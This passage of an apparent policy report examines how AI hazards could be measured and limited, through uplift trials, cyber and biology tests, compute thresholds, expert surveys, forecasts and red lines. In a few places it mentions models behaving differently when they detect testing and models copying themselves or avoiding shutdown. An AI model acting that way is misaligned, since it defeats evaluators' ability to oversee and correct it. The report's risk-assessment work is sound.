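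Nine cases are too few for these counts to prove much. There are 126 ways to choose four cases out of nine, and in 35 of them all four have a measurable endpoint, so the pattern in the table would appear 28% of the time even if endpoints made no difference to success. For small communities, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would appear by chance 17% of the time. The scores for buy-in separate the cases better, but they can be circular, because it is easy to conclude that a government lacked commitment from the fact that it abandoned the limit. Some evidence avoids this problem because it predates the decisions. The EU had opposed the hormones for years before Codex voted on them, and Kennedy was a well-known critic of vaccines long before he took office.

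The choice of cases creates a further bias, because researchers study famous disputes more than routine decisions. The Codex session that split 69 to 67 over ractopamine also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and over 150 food additive provisions. A random sample of expert limits would contain far more successes that drew little attention than this table does, and probably more advisory reports that governments never read.

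The details of each case are better evidence than the counts. In the bird flu and intrusion software cases, the lack of a measurable endpoint led directly to the failure, because competent people applied the same words and got different answers. A measurable endpoint therefore appears to be necessary for a limit that others can enforce, though it doesn't have to measure the hazard itself, as the containment rules for recombinant DNA show. A small community helps but isn't necessary, since radiation limits hold in hospitals all over the world. It also isn't sufficient, since the bird flu dispute involved only a few people.

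Government support also appears to be necessary once a limit becomes costly, and it seems to protect a limit more than mature science does. The best test is a case where political support changed while the science stayed about the same. The official position on beef hormones changed between 1991 and 1995, the government's view of the right particle limit changed with each administration, and the advice on hepatitis B changed within months of a change of committee. With radiation, by contrast, the science changed but the United States never adopted ICRP's lower limit for workers.

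This seems to conflict with the data on environmental treaties, where success nearly always went with a good understanding of the problem. The conflict may depend on when the cases are scored. Someone scoring the radiation and ozone cases today would count both as well understood, although neither was well understood when the experts started work.

Mature science makes a limit harder to remove when the law requires reasons for removing it, as the survival of the NRC's radiation model suggests. The EPA asked a court to strike down the particle limit, citing procedure and cost, and didn't try to show that 12 micrograms was safe. It lost because Congress had long ago required the agency to set limits based on health alone. The vaccine committee also had strong evidence, and laws tied insurance coverage to its advice, but its members had little protection against dismissal. A limit backed by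 an earlier legislature can therefore survive a later government's opposition, as long as the law protects both the limit and the people who advise on it.

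## What trials and tests show about measuring AI hazards

Toxicologists can set a limit for a sweetener because feeding studies connect a dose to an effect and any competent laboratory can measure the dose. In AI, the closest equivalent to a feeding study is an uplift trial, in which researchers give a model to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups do at a task that could help someone cause harm. The closest equivalent to measuring the dose is testing what a model can do by itself. Researchers now run many of these trials and tests, but they struggle to connect the results to harm.

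### Biology trials with and without a model

The first trials found little evidence that AI models help people plan biological attacks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test of 100 people by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Access to the GPT-4 model made their plans at most slightly more accurate than internet access did, and the difference could have been chance. An exercise by RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference either. The participants only wrote plans, and they used models that are now several generations old.

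*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested physical laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

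Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The range is so wide because very few participants finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate the internet group achieved, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

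Other results favoured the models. About 69% of participants with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

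One explanation for the weak effect is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which text can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another explanation is that the models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after rereading the participants' chats and notebooks for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) went on to succeed, which made the manual part look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual part may have been as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

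The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, and the next trial will probably have the same problem. One of the researchers who ran the 2025 trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. Developers launched four new frontier models while the participants were still working. The researcher suggests running a new trial every six months and notes that this one covered a single threat model, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. A trial of whether models help teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research.

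### Trials on a computer

Models help people far more when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four question sets that allowed this comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

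The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models, while chance decided which condition the 47 with programming experience got. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. (Those percentages give a ratio of 3.4 rather than 4.16, presumably because the study's estimate adjusts for differences between tasks.)

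Amazon ran a much larger study of a model it had not yet released. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some never used it, and some used it only to revise plans they had written without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

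The study defined "material uplift" before collecting any data. A difference had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. On an 11-point scale for accuracy, for example, the minimum was an average gain of 1 point. Only the radiological plans met the definition. Amazon then trained the model against such requests and updated its filters, and a repeat test found no material uplift.

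This is close to how an expert limit should work, with a written cut-off, a measurement and a safeguard that depends on the result. But the 10% figure is a convention, like the toxicologists' factor of 100, and another company could choose 5% or 20% and reach a different verdict on the same plans. The grades are also forecasts, because nobody carried out the attacks. The experts thought the average biological plan had about a 7% chance of delivering a weapon, and no ethical experiment could show whether they were right.

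For cyberattacks, most of the evidence comes from testing models without human users. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes how one undergraduate without hacking experience used an AI tool on practice challenges. A study of one student can show how a person works with such a tool, but not how much the tool helps people on average.

### From uplift to harm

Suppose an attack has four stages and an unaided novice has a 10% chance of completing each. The whole attack succeeds, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 50% makes the attack five times as likely to succeed, but it still fails 1,999 times out of 2,000. With the model's help, the expected number of successes per year is 0.005 if ten people try and 5 if 10,000 try.

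An uplift trial measures at most a few of the stages. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials, so their trial did not test whether a novice could have acquired them. The number of people who would attempt an attack is also unknown and may depend on the model, since some would try only if they thought they could succeed. The damage from a successful attack is uncertain too.

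Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to cover all the missing steps at once by surveying forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 respondents included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The researchers then asked them to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Given that fivefold uplift, the median estimate rose to 0.7%, slightly more than double the original.

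This is the closest thing AI has to a dose-response curve, and it consists of forecasters' opinions. The middle half of their original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The same forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with AI models would finish the 2025 trial, but 5% did. The virologists knew the laboratory work best, yet their median prediction of 40% was further off than any other group's.

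### What aviation can calculate

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is also too low to check by direct observation. A fleet would have to fly about 3 billion hours without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft has two that fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation can be wrong, for example when a single fire destroys both pumps, but manufacturers can test thousands of pumps, and investigators examine every crash.

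AI developers have no table of failure rates from which to calculate risk. A model's contribution to an attack depends on the user's skill, the wording of requests and the software connected to the model, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as still immature. Attackers, unlike equipment failures, also target whatever the defenders have overlooked. Developers therefore assess capability instead of risk. They check whether a model can do something dangerous and, if it can, treat harm as more likely without estimating how much more.

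### Marginal risk compared with what?

Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do. The result depends on what the model is compared with, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies' cyber policies use different comparisons. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools. Meta compares the price of an automated attack with the price of hiring criminals on the black market. Magic, a smaller developer, asks whether its model would cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold.

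Other developers compare a new model with an existing one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result. Even a large trial would have shown only whether Beam was more dangerous than Kimi K3, which might itself be too dangerous.

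There is a reasonable argument for comparing a new model with the best one already available, because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can use another that is just as capable. But if every developer accepts a model that helps attackers up to 20% more than the best one available, five successive releases can increase that help by a factor of 1.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.5, without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed baseline, such as internet search without AI, avoids this drift, but it becomes artificial once almost everyone uses AI to search.

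### Tests that models outgrow

Testing a model by itself is faster than running a trial with people, and the results are easier to reproduce. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of general progress. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model completes 50% of the tasks. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

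Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon (the length of tasks models can do) doubled every four months on METR's original chart, or eightfold in a year. At that rate, if the best models could do 20-hour tasks when a committee began a year's work on a limit, they could do 160-hour tasks when it finished.

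The measure has become harder to apply as models' time horizons have grown, because someone has to find out how long each task takes people, and that is expensive when a task occupies a specialist for a week. Journalist Timothy Lee warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR's new tasks have kept the chart useful for longer, but they mostly cover work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. A model's horizon therefore depends on the kind of work, which can't be seen from a single number of hours.

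The 50% success rate is also an odd choice for a safety limit because the risk depends on whether an attacker can retry. An attacker who can retry without getting caught has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, while one whose first failure alerts the victim may get only a single 50% chance.

Biology tests also go out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the questions no longer distinguish one model from another, although a harder group still does. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 new tasks based on raw laboratory data, because earlier tests relied on tidy images chosen for scientific papers. New tests like these are more realistic, but their scores can't be compared directly with those from earlier tests.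 Recent models also often detect signs that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Even a threshold with a number in it can be hard to check. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors in autumn 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually good access to the company. But in the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.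 People who have read the policy carefully still disagree about whether the company has reached the threshold, and most outsiders can't see the data that might settle the matter.

### How dangerous was Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. The company said the model was much better at both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence for each claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

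The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch combined about 15 cyber tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

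Epoch had to use some judgement to build the index. In one test, models had to exploit 898 known flaws in a particular way, but the test's designers estimated that this was possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. Epoch reports that any cap of 50% or more gives similar results. That is reassuring, though an inspector measuring a sweetener doesn't have to make this kind of estimate.

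The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people who search harder find more flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were good at it too. Distinguishing the effect of the model from the effect of the extra money would require giving an older model the same budget and software, and no such comparison is public.

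### Why training compute is easier to count

Training compute avoids most of these difficulties. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and an auditor can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

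The same amount of compute produces more capability every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a skill that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at first would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later, and a fixed compute threshold would then miss it. Capability also grows after training, when developers connect a model to other software or let it work for longer on each problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that such additions can make a biological AI system more capable than its underlying model. These changes add little or nothing to the original training compute count.

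Training compute also doesn't indicate what type of hazard a model poses. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous in a laboratory than a large one trained mainly on novels. The rules for recombinant DNA used a proxy too, but an airlock helps to contain a bacterium even if nobody knows how dangerous it is, whereas counting the operations used to train a model does nothing to contain it. The count can still identify models that deserve closer testing, and a rough proxy may be good enough for that purpose.

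### Turning capability into a probability

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating risk from test results with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. New evidence about one event can then be used to update the probabilities of the others. They apply the method to phishing, where criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. They break AI's effect into parts, such as more convincing text, better targeting and greater volume, and also consider how AI helps defenders.

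A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a network works and where its inputs would come from.

| Input | Value | Likely source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a new model makes phishing much more effective, before any test | 20% | Expert guess |
| Chance that the model passes a phishing test if it does, and if it doesn't | 90% and 30% | Experiments, if anyone has run them |
| Chance that criminals adopt it widely if it does, and if it doesn't | 50% and 10% | Expert guess, informed by past cases |
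| Chance of intolerable losses with wide adoption, and without | 30% and 5% | Fraud statistics and expert guess |

If the model passes the test, the chance that it makes phishing much more effective rises from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. The chance of wide adoption becomes 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 10%, or 27%. The chance of intolerable losses rises from 9.5% to 0.27 × 30% + 0.73 × 5%, or about 12%.

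If another expert thought that wide adoption would lead to intolerable losses 60% of the time instead of 30%, the final figure would rise from 12% to 20%. With a limit of 15%, whether the model crossed it would then depend on the choice of expert and hardly at all on the test. Someone also has to make the political decision of how large a loss is intolerable.

The method still has an advantage over a bare capability threshold, because people using it must write down each guess separately. A critic can then attack one guess without rejecting the whole estimate, and better data can replace the guesses one at a time. Fraud statistics already exist for phishing, but almost all the equivalent numbers for a biological attack would be guesses. Jackson and colleagues don't offer a definitive threshold even for cyber risk, and describe their work as a way to build one.

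### Are cyber tests good enough to start with?

A regulator could reasonably object that this standard is too high. Radiologists adopted their first dose limit when they knew little about cancer risk and measured dose in a crude unit. Cyber tests are arguably less crude. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a simulated network, and testers can let the model attempt the entire attack, which no one can do with a biological weapon.

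Cybersecurity also has evidence from real attacks, so the route from capability to harm is much less hypothetical than in biology. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in one month of 2025. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

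Separate testers reached similar conclusions about Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has made its cyber tests steadily harder since 2023, found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks, as reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, argues that the company's own results and the independent ones together justify urgent government action.

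An expert body could use that result as a provisional limit, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that completes the attack, but the test would need more attempts first. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true rate of up to 31%. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to between 21% and 40%. Running a model 90 more times costs money, but it takes far less effort than recruiting several hundred more people for a laboratory trial.

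The harder problem is that the simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Crossing a safety limit based on these tests would therefore show that a model is dangerous to the many poorly defended organisations, but not whether it threatens a bank or a power grid.

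On balance, the objection is right about safeguards that a government can relax later, such as giving defenders access a few months before everyone else. A mistake with such a safeguard causes some delay, as the early containment rules for recombinant DNA did. The tests are too weak to justify a permanent ban or to certify that a model scoring below the limit is safe. Whoever sets a provisional limit would also have to keep replacing the test it is based on. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on two of the established cyber tests in Epoch's index, so a limit based on either test could no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous successor.

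## Whether experts agree on the threats and the limits

When tests can't connect a capability to harm, an expert body has to rely on its members' judgement. AI experts can disagree about how fast capabilities will grow, whether a given capability leads to harm, and how much harm is acceptable. Surveys often mix these questions. Someone who opposes a strict limit on AI in biology may think that models won't be good enough for years, that attackers would lack the laboratory skill to succeed, or that new medicines are worth some extra risk. Better evidence could change the first two opinions but not the last.

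### What experts want from a threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people to say what they wanted. Of these, 268 belonged to a network of experts that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 were other AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 of the 379 took part, each rating up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

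Participants agreed most about procedure. The statement with the highest average score (1.56) was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and the one with the lowest (−1.43) was that AI companies alone should set them. Participants also leaned against having governments alone set thresholds (−0.42) and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people most affected (1.08). In a 2024 survey of 76 specialists by Risto Uuk and colleagues, 51% to 78%, depending on the type of risk, similarly favoured thresholds set by third parties.

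Schuett and colleagues compared several kinds of threshold. Their definition of a capability threshold takes safeguards into account, so a company can go ahead with a capable model if it adds enough protection. They defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

| Average agreement, from −2 to 2 | Compute thresholds | Capability thresholds | Red lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
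| Thresholds of this kind should exist | 0.28 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| They should help decide whether to pause development | – | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| They should help decide whether to withdraw a released system | – | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| A company that crosses one should tell an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| A company that crosses one should tell the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |

Participants disagreed most over the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. People from the private sector tended to oppose using compute even to pick out models for closer testing (−0.17), while everyone else tended to support it (0.79). In an open consultation on the OECD's website, 45 people answered six open-ended questions, including one on how appropriate compute thresholds are for limiting AI risks. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted it used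 only alongside other thresholds. Three thought it was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed it. The respondents volunteered, so the counts are weak evidence of public opinion.

Some of the survey answers are in tension. Participants agreed that capability thresholds should follow from threat models (1.05), and agreed about as strongly that the lack of agreed threat models makes such thresholds hard to set (1.06). They wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds but were much less keen on expressing them as numbers (0.62), even though numerical thresholds are easier to verify than verbal ones. The support for pausing at a red line is also less informative than it looks, because anyone who calls a capability unacceptable regardless of safeguards has almost agreed to pause. None of the 98 statements specified where a threshold should lie.

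### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, experts divided their probability among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

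The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, assuming no new safeguards, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design (21.5%), and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%, but the estimate for every risk was still at least 5%. The experts disagreed about priorities. When each of them picked the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

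These probabilities are hard to take literally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. For 2031, experts gave at most a one-in-four chance. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a similar probability for a catastrophe from just one of 24 risks, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Their definition also included intangible harms, which may partly explain why the probabilities are so close, but the choice of experts and the wording of the question clearly affect the answers a lot.

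Experts may disagree partly because they know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them, and a single survey can't establish which.

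*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether discussion would reduce disagreement among 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (roughly, human extinction or a collapse without recovery). The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far after long discussions. The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, knowing the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

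### Forecasting when a model will reach a limit

Companies need time to build safeguards, so an expert body would have to notice early that models were approaching a limit. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

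| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
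| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

These four mistakes are connected, because one wrong assumption could spoil many forecasts. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Some people forecast well over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. This error matters because cyber tests are the closest to being usable for a safety limit.

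Forecasts can go out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. The survey asked what the longest METR time horizon would be by the end of the year, measured at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

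People who study the question full time were surprised too. In the spring, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already moved its forecasts to earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change in August.

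A much larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2<sup>0.8</sup>. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

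The new forecast may also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside tests have been accurate in some cases and too high in others. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. But forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the 2025 laboratory trial with a model's help. People have underestimated what models can do on a computer but sometimes overestimated the effects elsewhere, so a commission can't correct for past errors by assuming that everything will happen sooner than forecast.

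### Which disagreements a commission could narrow

Disagreement about the speed of progress is the easiest to narrow, because new results settle it within months or years and companies already hold some of the evidence. The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their minds largely because of one report by evaluators with unusual access to Anthropic. A commission with similar access to every developer could learn of a change in the pace of progress sooner than outsiders. It could also avoid some forecasting by tying its limits to capabilities instead of dates, though companies would still need advance notice.

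Whether a capability leads to harm is harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute separated this question from the speed of progress by asking people to estimate the risk under different scenarios. The median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if progress by 2030 is rapid. This fivefold difference is small compared with the roughly 170-fold gap between Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups. The surveys asked about different events, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the speed of progress isn't the two groups' main disagreement.

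A commission could probably make progress on cyberattacks, since real incidents show how criminals use models and what damage results. It would have much less evidence on engineered viruses or on AI systems that escape human control. Even if its members agreed, a lot of uncertainty would remain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts, and the rest was each expert's own uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may yield a very broad range instead of a clear limit.

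More evidence can't settle how much harm is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues' participants were about equally lukewarm on basing acceptable risk on expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about basing it on the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02).

A government that applied the UK's nuclear safety limits to AI would have to act on either group's estimate, though far more drastically if it believed the concerned group. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the concerned group's 20% is about a 3-in-1,000 risk of death per year for each person, 29 times the 1 in 10,000 that the UK nuclear industry treats as unacceptable. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1.6 in 100,000 a year. This is below the unacceptable level but well above the one in a million that counts as broadly acceptable, so a nuclear operator would still have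 to look for affordable ways to reduce it. Whether to apply these limits to AI is a political choice, since voters might accept more risk from AI in return for larger benefits.

Many people want more caution without saying where a limit should be. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their statement doesn't specify a capability at which anyone should use those tools.

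### Are red lines too vague?

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its supporters argue that governments can start with a few outcomes that almost everyone finds unacceptable and leave the harder cases for later.

Saeri and colleagues' results give this some support. Their experts also rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk. They counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of the experts were within one point of the median. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale can't explain this difference, because it makes consensus easier in the middle, where three answers are within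 one point of the median, than at the end, where only two are.

Critics object that the lines are too vague to trigger anything. The call doesn't define them, but a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed five at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. One line is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses". Based on the AI-assisted extortion and spying campaigns of 2025, one expert could say that AI had crossed this line, and another could say it hadn't because people directed both operations. A second line is that no system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Under a literal reading, a company could automate almost all its research and stay within the limit as long as somebody approved the work and helped a little.

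Agreement about extreme cases is less useful when capabilities grow gradually. Suppose some experts would require safeguards once a model can do four-hour hacking tasks, while others would wait until it can do 64-hour tasks. If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every four months, a government that waits until all the experts agree will act 16 months after some of them first wanted it to.

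*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Under this approach, a commission might choose a threshold of eight hours on a particular test, even though nobody could prove that eight was better than six or twelve. Red lines about what people do with AI require fewer such choices. A rule against letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons is fairly clear because it concerns the chain of command, even if other countries would struggle to check compliance.

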